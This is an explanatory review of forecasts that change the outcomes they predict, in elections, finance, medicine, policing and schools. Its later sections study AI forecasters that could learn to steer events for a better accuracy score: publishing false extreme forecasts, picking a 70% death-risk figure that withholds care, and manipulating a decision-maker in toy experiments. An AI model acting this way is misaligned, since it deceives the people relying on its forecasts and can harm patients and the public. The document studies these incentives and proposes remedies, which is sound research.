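Financial markets can react to a forecast within minutes. On election night in 2018, the live forecast on the website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives, an error caused by partial vote counts. Westwood and colleagues show that betting odds on the Republicans rose above 50% soon afterwards and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Because the forecast was wrong, the episode resembles an accidental experiment, but traders could also see the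 partial counts, and some may have made the same mistake independently.

Finance researchers have studied a slower version of this effect. Academic papers have described many company characteristics that predicted which shares would do well, such as a low price relative to the company's assets. Once a paper is published, investors can buy shares with the characteristic it describes. Their buying raises the price and lowers later returns, so publishing the prediction makes it less accurate.

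A fall in returns after publication could also have a purely statistical cause. Researchers who try many characteristics and publish the best will partly have selected lucky ones, and luck does not last. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated the two causes by splitting the history of 97 predictors into three periods:

1. the years of data that the original researchers used,
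2. the time between the end of those data and publication,
3. the time after publication.

Any returns that came from luck in the original data should already be gone in the second period, after that data ends but before publication, when few investors know about the predictor. Returns were 26% lower in this period than in the original one, and 58% lower in the third period, after publication. A strategy that earned 1% a month in the original data would therefore earn 0.74% before publication and 0.42% after it. McLean and Pontiff attribute the 0.32-percentage-point difference to investors who learned about the predictor from the published paper. This estimate may be too low, since some investors read drafts before publication.

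Their explanation implies that returns should hold up better where trading is difficult, and predictors that relied on risky, rarely traded shares did keep higher returns. The original findings also seem to have been mostly genuine. In *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, Chen and Zimmermann (2022) recalculated the predictors that had been clearly significant in the original papers, and 98% of them were significant again.

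Two later studies make it less certain that publication caused the decline. In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2020) examined 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere could have read the same papers, but trading on them may have been harder or more expensive. Alternatively, something specific to the US market may have caused the decline.

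In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann created something close to a control group for published predictors. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns in the past, without relying on theory or published research. These ratios kept about half of their predictive power in later years, much the same as published predictors, so publication may have little to do with the decline. However, a mechanical search through thousands of ratios probably selects more that predicted returns only by chance than researchers do, so the two groups could have declined equally for different reasons. Investors may also have discovered some of the ratios themselves.

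### When a bad prognosis comes true

A doctor who receives a forecast can change the outcome much more directly than a voter can. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how a doctor's response to a forecast can harm patients with no sign of a problem in the usual accuracy measures.

Suppose a hospital uses radiotherapy to treat 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. After a year, 70 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive. A model fitted to these data forecasts survival chances of 70% and 40%. The hospital then stops giving radiotherapy to patients with a forecast below 50%, to spare them the burden of treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond especially well to radiation, and without it only 10 in 100 of these patients survive the year.

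The table shows the effect on the model's accuracy. The ranking score, usually called the AUC, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment withheld below 50% | The same, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
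| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Forecast for fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Ranking score (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.195 | 0.150 |

Thirty more patients die, but both scores improve. Using the model has made the two groups' outcomes differ more, so the model can more easily separate survivors from those who die.

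A calibration check would detect a problem at first, since the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which only 10% survive. But the usual response is to retrain the model. The new forecast of 10% is calibrated, and it makes withholding treatment seem even more justified.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model is useless for treatment decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after deployment. In the example, the original forecast of 40% stays calibrated only if 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours still survive after their treatment changes, which means the new treatment did not change their average survival.

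The hospital wrongly took a poor prognosis as a sign that treatment would not help. A conditional forecast, such as 40% survival with radiotherapy and 10% without, would have prevented this mistake. If survival had been 40% either way, withholding treatment would have spared patients the side effects without reducing their chance of survival.

The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how common such harm is. Doctors have long suspected it in intensive care, where a poor prognosis can lead to the withdrawal of life support. Becker and colleagues (2001) studied patients with bleeding in the brain and concluded that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of the outcome. In forecasts fitted to the records of such patients, deaths that follow withdrawal count as evidence that the patients could not have survived.

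Medical forecasts can also prevent the outcome they predict. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Taiwan with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Software used each patient's electrocardiogram to estimate the risk of death, and only some of the doctors received its warnings. Within 90 days, 3.6% of these doctors' patients died, compared with 4.3% of the other doctors' patients. The benefit was mainly among patients whom the software rated as high-risk. The warnings therefore made the model's forecasts too pessimistic. Auditors who checked only accuracy would count the deaths this model prevented against it, and the deaths the radiotherapy model caused in its favour.

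### Patrols that create their own evidence

Police departments usually forecast crime from their own records, which depend on where officers have been. Suppose a patrol in the north of a town records a crime with probability 0.5 and a patrol in the south with probability 0.4. In the first year, the police send 500 patrols to each district and record 250 crimes in the north and 200 in the south. If they divide the next year's 1,000 patrols in proportion to these records, 55.6% go north. Those patrols record about 278 crimes, compared with 178 in the south, so 61% of patrols go north in the third year.

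Each round multiplies the ratio of northern to southern patrols by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. After ten rounds, 90% of patrols are in the north, although crime is only 25% more frequent there. If the two districts have equal crime rates but the old records are split 60 to 40, the split stays at 60 to 40 on average, and collecting more data does not reveal the error.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) analyse a similar loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They represent the crime records as balls of two colours in an urn:

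1. Draw a ball at random, send a patrol to the district of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. If the patrol finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

Let p be the north's share of the balls, and let a and b be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in the north and in the south. The expected number of new balls per patrol is pa for the north and (1 − p)b for the south, so the north's share of new balls is

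pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is larger than p whenever a is larger than b, so the north's share keeps rising, and eventually nearly all patrols go there.

Their correction gives less weight to crimes from the district that gets more patrols. When a patrol finds a crime, the police add it to the data with a probability equal to the other district's current share of the balls. If the north has 80% of the balls, a crime found there is added with probability 0.2, and one found in the south with probability 0.8. The expected additions become p(1 − p)a and (1 − p)pb. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, so the north's share of new balls is a/(a + b), or 55.6% in the example, whatever its current share.

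If one district gets 80% of the patrols, the correction would discard the records of 70% of the crimes police find. It also works only if patrols keep visiting both districts, and it cannot correct for officers who record an offence in one district that they would overlook in the other.

Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they arrive regardless of where the patrols are. Suppose that for every patrol sent anywhere in the town, residents report an average of 0.5 crimes in the north and 0.4 in the south, and the police add these to the crimes that patrols find. The north's share then settles at 58% instead of approaching 100%. This is still more than the north's 55.6% share of the crimes residents report, which fits Ensign and colleagues' finding that reported crimes reduce the feedback without removing it.

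These results come from models and simulations, and a field trial suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the type of crime. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler and colleagues (2015) had Los Angeles police follow an algorithm's maps on some randomly chosen days and a crime analyst's maps on others. They estimated that patrols following the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while the analyst's maps had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had founded the company that sold the algorithm, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

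The trial covered burglary and vehicle crime, which victims usually report whether or not an officer is nearby. A patrol that deters burglars therefore lowers the recorded count and makes the forecast self-negating. Drug offences mostly enter the records only when officers find them, so more patrols raise the count and make the forecast self-confirming. A model that combines both types of crime could have both problems.

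### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's public schools use a system that predicts each student's chance of graduating on time and labels some as high-risk so that staff can help them. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated nearly a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The predictions were accurate in that students with worse scores dropped out more often.

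To find out whether the warnings helped, they compared students on either side of the system's thresholds. The labels may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the data were also consistent with no effect. As described above, threshold comparisons can fail to distinguish a useful effect of a few points from noise, even with hundreds of students on each side.

The result also does not show where the system fell short, if it did. Staff may have ignored the labels, had no effective help to offer, or helped students on both sides of the threshold. The comparison would underestimate the system's overall benefit only in the last case.

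Perdomo and colleagues then question whether the state needs individual forecasts. They argue that it could target help about as efficiently by school and district, because a student's surroundings explain much of the risk of dropping out. On this view, better predictions would do little for graduation, and the money might do more good in schools with high dropout rates.

A randomised trial found clearer short-term effects. *Getting Students on Track for Graduation* (Faria and colleagues, 2017) reports on 73 high schools randomly assigned either to adopt an early warning system or to continue as before. After a year, 10% of students in schools with the system were chronically absent, compared with 14% in the other schools, and 21% had failed a course, compared with 26%. The schools with the system also received a detailed procedure for acting on the warnings, so the trial does not show what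 the forecasts achieved by themselves. It also ended too early to measure graduation.

### Sizes, directions and missing evidence

The table lists the best available estimates. They are in different units, so they do not show in which field forecasts matter most.

| Forecast | Measured effect | Does the forecast become more or less true? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of winning, 40 points from even | Voting down 6.9 points | Depends on which side stays at home | Randomised game |
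| Market odds of 84% instead of 50% | 20 points more name the favourite | Unknown, as nobody measured votes | Randomised survey |
| Published stock predictor | Returns down by a further 32% of their original level | Less | Comparison over time |
| Warning of a high risk of death | Deaths down from 4.3% to 3.6% | Less | Randomised trial |
| Map of likely burglaries | Crime down 7.4% | Less | Randomised trial |
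| Dropout label | Graduation up by a few per cent, or not at all | Less, if there is an effect | Threshold comparison |

In most of the real-world cases, the forecast made itself less accurate. This is partly because institutions run trials of warnings that they hope will prevent something, and a warning that succeeds is self-negating. Nobody would approve a trial meant to make a bad prognosis come true, so the evidence for self-fulfilling forecasts consists mostly of theory, simulations and old records. The table therefore cannot show whether self-negating or self-fulfilling forecasts are more common.

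The estimates from medicine, policing and schools also combine the effect of the forecast with the effect of the response. In the Taiwanese trial, the warning saved lives only because doctors could help the patients. A hospital with the same software but no free intensive-care beds might see no effect. To separate the two effects, a trial would need at least three groups: one that gets ordinary care, one whose doctors receive the forecasts, and one in which patients chosen without the forecasts get the additional treatment.

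Research on elections still lacks a field experiment that measures how forecasts affect votes. In the United States, public records show who voted, though not for whom. Researchers could send market odds to randomly chosen voters, send the others a neutral message, and compare turnout afterwards. To detect an effect of one percentage point reliably, they would need about 39,000 people in each group. If only one person in five read the message, the average effect would be a fifth as large, and the groups would have to be 25 times as big. A platform or news organisation that already shows odds to millions of people could run the test much more easily by hiding them from a random part of its audience, though it may be reluctant to find out the effect.

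## Whether rewarding accuracy gives a forecaster reason to influence events

A forecaster whose published forecasts change what happens can improve its accuracy score by steering people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Proper scoring rules then do not guarantee honesty, so a reward for accuracy can favour false forecasts. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems trained on such rewards would learn to make false forecasts.

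### When a false forecast scores best

Suppose drivers fill up early when they expect a petrol shortage, so that publishing a probability p makes the true probability

q = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The only honest forecast, meaning one that equals the probability it leads to, is 0.5, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. A forecaster who publishes 0 believes that doing so makes the probability 0.1, but gets a better expected score of 0.10.

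In general the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which simplifies to q(1 − 2p) + p². In this example it equals

0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 0.5, so every other forecast scores better than the honest one. Forecasts of 0 and 1 tie for the best score, although a shortage follows 10% of the time after the first and 90% of the time after the second.

A forecaster can also gain from dishonesty when the forecast has a weaker effect on the outcome. Suppose a forecast of p makes the true probability q = 0.49 + 0.3p. The honest forecast is 0.7, with an expected score of 0.21 (lower is better). The best-scoring forecast is 0.85, which leads to a true probability of 0.745 and an expected score of 0.201. The forecaster overstates the probability by more than ten percentage points to improve the expected score by less than 0.01.

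To see how far off the best-scoring forecast can be, let r be the slope of the response, which is 0.3 here. If the best forecast lies between 0 and 1, the slope of the expected score is zero there:

r(1 − 2p) − 2q + 2p = 0, so p − q = r(p − ½).

The error equals the slope of the response times the forecast's distance from 0.5, so its size is at most half the slope. A forecaster whose forecasts are self-fulfilling can score better by exaggerating, and one whose forecasts are self-negating can score better by moving towards 0.5. If the response is a straight line with a slope above 0.5, the best-scoring forecast is always 0 or 1.

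Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that the best-scoring forecast is honest when forecasts affect outcomes. If the way outcomes respond to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, a best-scoring forecast between the extremes has zero probability of being honest. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random responses, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. The responses were invented, so this does not show how large the errors would be in practice.

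*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a case where the best-scoring forecast leads to avoidable deaths. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

| Forecast risk of death | Extra care? | True risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
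| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

The forecaster cannot give an honest forecast here, because the response to the forecast jumps at 70%. A forecast of exactly 70% gets the best score, and it is the highest forecast at which patients still don't get the care they need.

### A scoring rule that makes honesty pay

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for events with two possible outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the user likes. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast of p when forecasts have no influence, with higher scores being better. Let g be the slope of G and g′ the slope of g. The condition for the best forecast then becomes

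p − q = r × g(p)/g′(p).

For the Brier score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − ½. If the user instead chooses g(p) = e^(kp), the ratio is 1/k for every p. In the petrol example, setting k = 40 limits the error to 0.8/40, or two percentage points.

But the penalties become extremely uneven. With k = 40, the rule penalizes a given misstatement e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times as heavily when the true probability is 0.75 as when it is 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

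Even an honest forecaster may have several forecasts to choose from. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers react so that

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. The exponential rule favours a forecast near 90%, which makes a run very likely. Swapping the two outcomes in the rule reverses this preference, but that requires knowing which outcome is worse. The Brier score is no better, because a forecast of 100% scores best and leads to a run 94.6% of the time.

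### Whether training would teach a model to use its influence

A score that rewards influence does not automatically produce a model that seeks it. Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes the model in small steps that reduce its error. Suppose the petrol forecast is 0.4, which makes the probability of a shortage 0.42. Ordinary training treats the recorded outcomes as fixed and raises the forecast towards 0.42. A forecaster trying to exploit its influence would lower the forecast, because the expected score, where lower is better, is 0.244 at a forecast of 0.4 and 0.226 at 0.3.

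If the operator keeps retraining in this way, the petrol forecast settles at the honest value of 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that several such procedures lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. The procedures do not choose among honest forecasts by their scores, but the result can still be harmful. In the bank example, retraining ends at 10% if it starts below 60% and at 90% if it starts above.

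In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose removing the incentive. They would train a predictor on a fixed dataset and never use the consequences of its published predictions to reward it or to choose which version of the model to keep. A model's forecasts cannot change outcomes already in its training data, so training gives it no direct reason to influence events.

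This does not prove that the model will never do so. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers, that such patterns are rare among possible predictors, and that training has no signal that would lead to them. They prove a limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor, but the proof depends on assumptions about how rare these patterns are and how training behaves. They also have not yet built the software that would prepare the data. An earlier paper on the same proposed system, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), acknowledges that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable.

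Hudson names four ways in which a model could learn to use its influence even if nobody deliberately trains it to:

- The model may search, meaning that it considers several forecasts and publishes the one with the best expected score. If it can predict how drivers will react, it will prefer 0 or 1 to 0.5.
- Developers or customers may select among models by their results. A model that happens to publish extreme petrol forecasts will look more accurate than an honest one used in another town.
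- A model trained only on past data may generalise badly. It may learn to pursue a good score rather than to describe the world, a difference that becomes visible only once its forecasts have influence.
- Developers may use a training method not based on gradients, which might reward influence directly.

Search seems the most serious route, because it requires no trial and error. A system that learned only from live outcomes could easily miss a weak incentive. In the example where 0.85 scores better than 0.7, it would need about 12,000 outcomes for each of the two forecasts to detect the difference reliably, because individual scores vary far more than the expected gain of 0.009. But in the petrol example, a few dozen outcomes would be enough to find that 0 scores better than 0.5.

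### Experiments so far

The best experimental evidence concerns selection. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had programs repeatedly predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero for both minimized the expected squared error in the current round. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number added at least 0.25 to that error, but it made the next round easier by removing all variation in the other number.

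Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make the false prediction. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the false prediction, although the measure of accuracy had not changed.

A second test found a cause other than selection. One action lowered the immediate reward but raised the next one. A program using Q-learning, a standard method, and set to value only immediate rewards should have avoided this action, but in three of five runs it chose it 80–90% of the time. The program usually repeated its previous action, so it credited the current action with the benefit of the previous one. A short-sighted objective therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

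Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which articles users will click. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The researchers had built the recommender's influence on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that selection can exploit this influence, but not how strong it is among real readers.

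Experiments with language models have mostly measured accuracy. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions and rewarded for a good Brier score. It learned to search less often, and its calibration improved by 30–40%. On 265 test questions its score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. All the training questions had already resolved, so the model could not have influenced the answers.

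Such training can still produce extreme forecasts. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that when models are rewarded for matching outcomes, their forecasts may drift towards 0% or 100% if training continues too long. This drift alone therefore does not show that a model has learned to use its influence.

No known published experiment shows a deployed AI forecaster influencing events to improve its score. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, because hardly anyone has tested for it. The known cases of interference involve people. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes a suspicious 2017 poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead in Michigan's Senate race. The price of a bet on his opponent, the sitting senator, then fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Traders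 on the betting site PredictIt may have invented the poll to profit from the price change, though a political scientist who followed the case thought they mainly wanted to fool the press. Both motives differ from a reward for accurate forecasts. The post asks readers for more examples of systems that make the world more predictable.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to reward a model only when its forecast could not have affected anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose the following procedure:

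1. The model makes a forecast, which nobody sees yet.
2. With a small probability, the software hides the forecast permanently. It waits for the outcome and rewards the model using a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise, the model receives a reward of zero and the software shuts it down. Only then do people read the forecast.

The model is not rewarded for influencing readers, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. In the intensive-care example, assuming that patients get no extra care without a forecast, it would report a 90% risk of death. Doctors who read this would give the extra care, and the risk would fall to 20%. The forecast would be wrong about what happens but useful as a warning.

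Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the method on 26 imaginary companies. If nobody read the forecast, a company made a fixed profit. If people read it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 with its forecast hidden, the model forecasts 6, and publication raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A published forecast would have had to be 10.5 to come true, so the method does not suit investors who want to know what will happen.

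Scoring a model only on forecasts that are hidden from people wastes most of the data. If the software hides 1% of forecasts, the model needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. Hiding a warning about a patient or an epidemic may also be unacceptable. And if people ask a second AI system when a forecast is hidden, the first may start to predict the effects of the second system's answer. For example, five competing traffic apps in the same town would have this problem unless they all hid their forecasts on the same mornings.

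*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the system uses a model of the world to calculate what the best answer would be if nobody read it. Real forecasts then don't have to be hidden, which saves data and prevents missed warnings, but the answer can be wrong if the model is wrong about what happens without a forecast.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy subtracts the average score of the other forecasters from each forecaster's own score. In the petrol example, one forecaster publishes a forecast and a rival then makes a private one. If the first publishes 0, the rival can state the true probability of a shortage, 0.1. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is then 0.10 and the rival's is 0.09, so the first loses by 0.01, since lower scores are better. If the first publishes 0.5, the rival can at best get the same score. Making shortages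 rarer improves both scores equally, so it no longer gives either forecaster an advantage.

The expected difference between the two scores is (p − q)², the penalty term that Boeken and colleagues also keep in their remedy. Competition removes the reward for events that are easy to predict, without anyone having to estimate q from repeated cases, but only if the rival knows q. A rival that always forecasts 0.5 always scores 0.25, and publishing 0 beats it by 0.15 on average.

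Hudson's main result concerns conditional forecasts. In the intensive-care unit, the procedure would work as follows:

1. Two forecasters each state the risk of death with and without extra care.
2. For each option, the doctor uses the more favourable of the two forecasts, then chooses the option with the lower risk.
3. After the outcome, each forecaster receives its own score minus the other's.

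A single forecaster would get a better score by falsely claiming that extra care makes death more likely, because the outcome is easier to predict without extra care. Suppose instead that there are two forecasters, and one claims a 95% risk of death with extra care while the other honestly states 20%. The doctor believes the lower figure and gives the care. The false forecast then has an expected Brier score of 0.72 and the honest one 0.16, where lower is better. If both forecasters make the false claim, either can improve their score by switching to the truth.

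Hudson proves that the doctor chooses the best option whenever neither forecaster could gain by changing its forecasts alone. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. The result guarantees honest forecasts about the chosen option, but not necessarily about the other one. Two copies of one model would have the equal knowledge that the proof assumes, but if they always give the same answers, the difference between their scores is zero whether they lie or not. Training therefore has to treat one copy's forecast as fixed while adjusting the other's.

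In Hudson's toy experiments, models predicted the outcomes of eight possible actions, and an imaginary decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. The training deliberately rewarded influence on that choice. Without competition, the models became better at predicting the outcomes of the actions they steered the decision-maker towards, but worse across all actions. When models competed under the joint score, accuracy across all actions kept improving, and so did the decision-maker's results. The joint score also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. The method can therefore work when the incentive to influence decisions is strong, but nobody has yet shown that it works with language models and real events.

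Krueger and colleagues tested a related idea called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of its environment after every step, so that another program benefits from any influence it had. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in most versions of the two simple tests but did not work well in the simulated recommender.

### Limiting the audience or the possible answers

An operator can also weaken the incentive by showing the forecast to fewer people. In the example with an honest forecast of 0.7, suppose only a third of the audience sees the forecast and the rest behave as if it were 0.7. The slope of the response then falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The best-scoring forecast becomes 0.725 and the true probability about 0.70, which cuts the error from 10.5 to about 2 percentage points.

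The number of people who read a forecast is a poor measure of its influence. A forecast that only a finance minister sees can affect events more than one that a million people read and ignore. Restricting access also deprives other people of useful information and gives those who have it an advantage in markets.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest limiting the possible answers, for example to a list that people have checked in advance. This can stop a powerful system from writing a persuasive or dangerous message, but it does not remove the incentive to choose an answer that makes itself true. If the system is asked whether a bank run will happen, answering "yes" could be enough to start one. They advise against asking such a system any question whose answer could make an unlikely event likely.

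### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test language models in a game where the players' responses to forecasts are known exactly. The table shows three versions of the game, all with the same honest forecast.

| Players' response | True probability | Honest forecast | Best-scoring forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the forecast | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Make it more accurate | 0.49 + 0.3p | 0.70 | 0.85 |
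| React against it | 0.91 − 0.3p | 0.70 | 0.66 |

A model that uses its influence would forecast more than 0.7 in the second version and less than 0.7 in the third. Ordinary overconfidence cannot explain this pattern, because an overconfident model would forecast more than 0.7 in every version.

The researchers would train identical copies of one model in different ways: one on past rounds only, one on live rounds in which players saw its forecasts, one only on forecasts hidden from players, and one with a joint score. They would also train a group of copies on past rounds and repeatedly keep those with the best live scores. Because training needs many rounds, they could use simulated players for it and paid human players for the final test. Before each test round, they would tell the model how players respond and whether the players will see the forecast.

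Operators of deployed systems could run a simpler check by randomly hiding some forecasts and comparing their errors with those of published ones. They would need to estimate how readers respond, because honest forecasts can also become less accurate once people react to them.

If only the copies trained or selected on live results used their influence, developers could largely avoid the problem by keeping those results out of training and model selection. That precaution would not be enough if the copy trained only on past rounds also moved its forecasts in the predicted directions when it knew players would read them.
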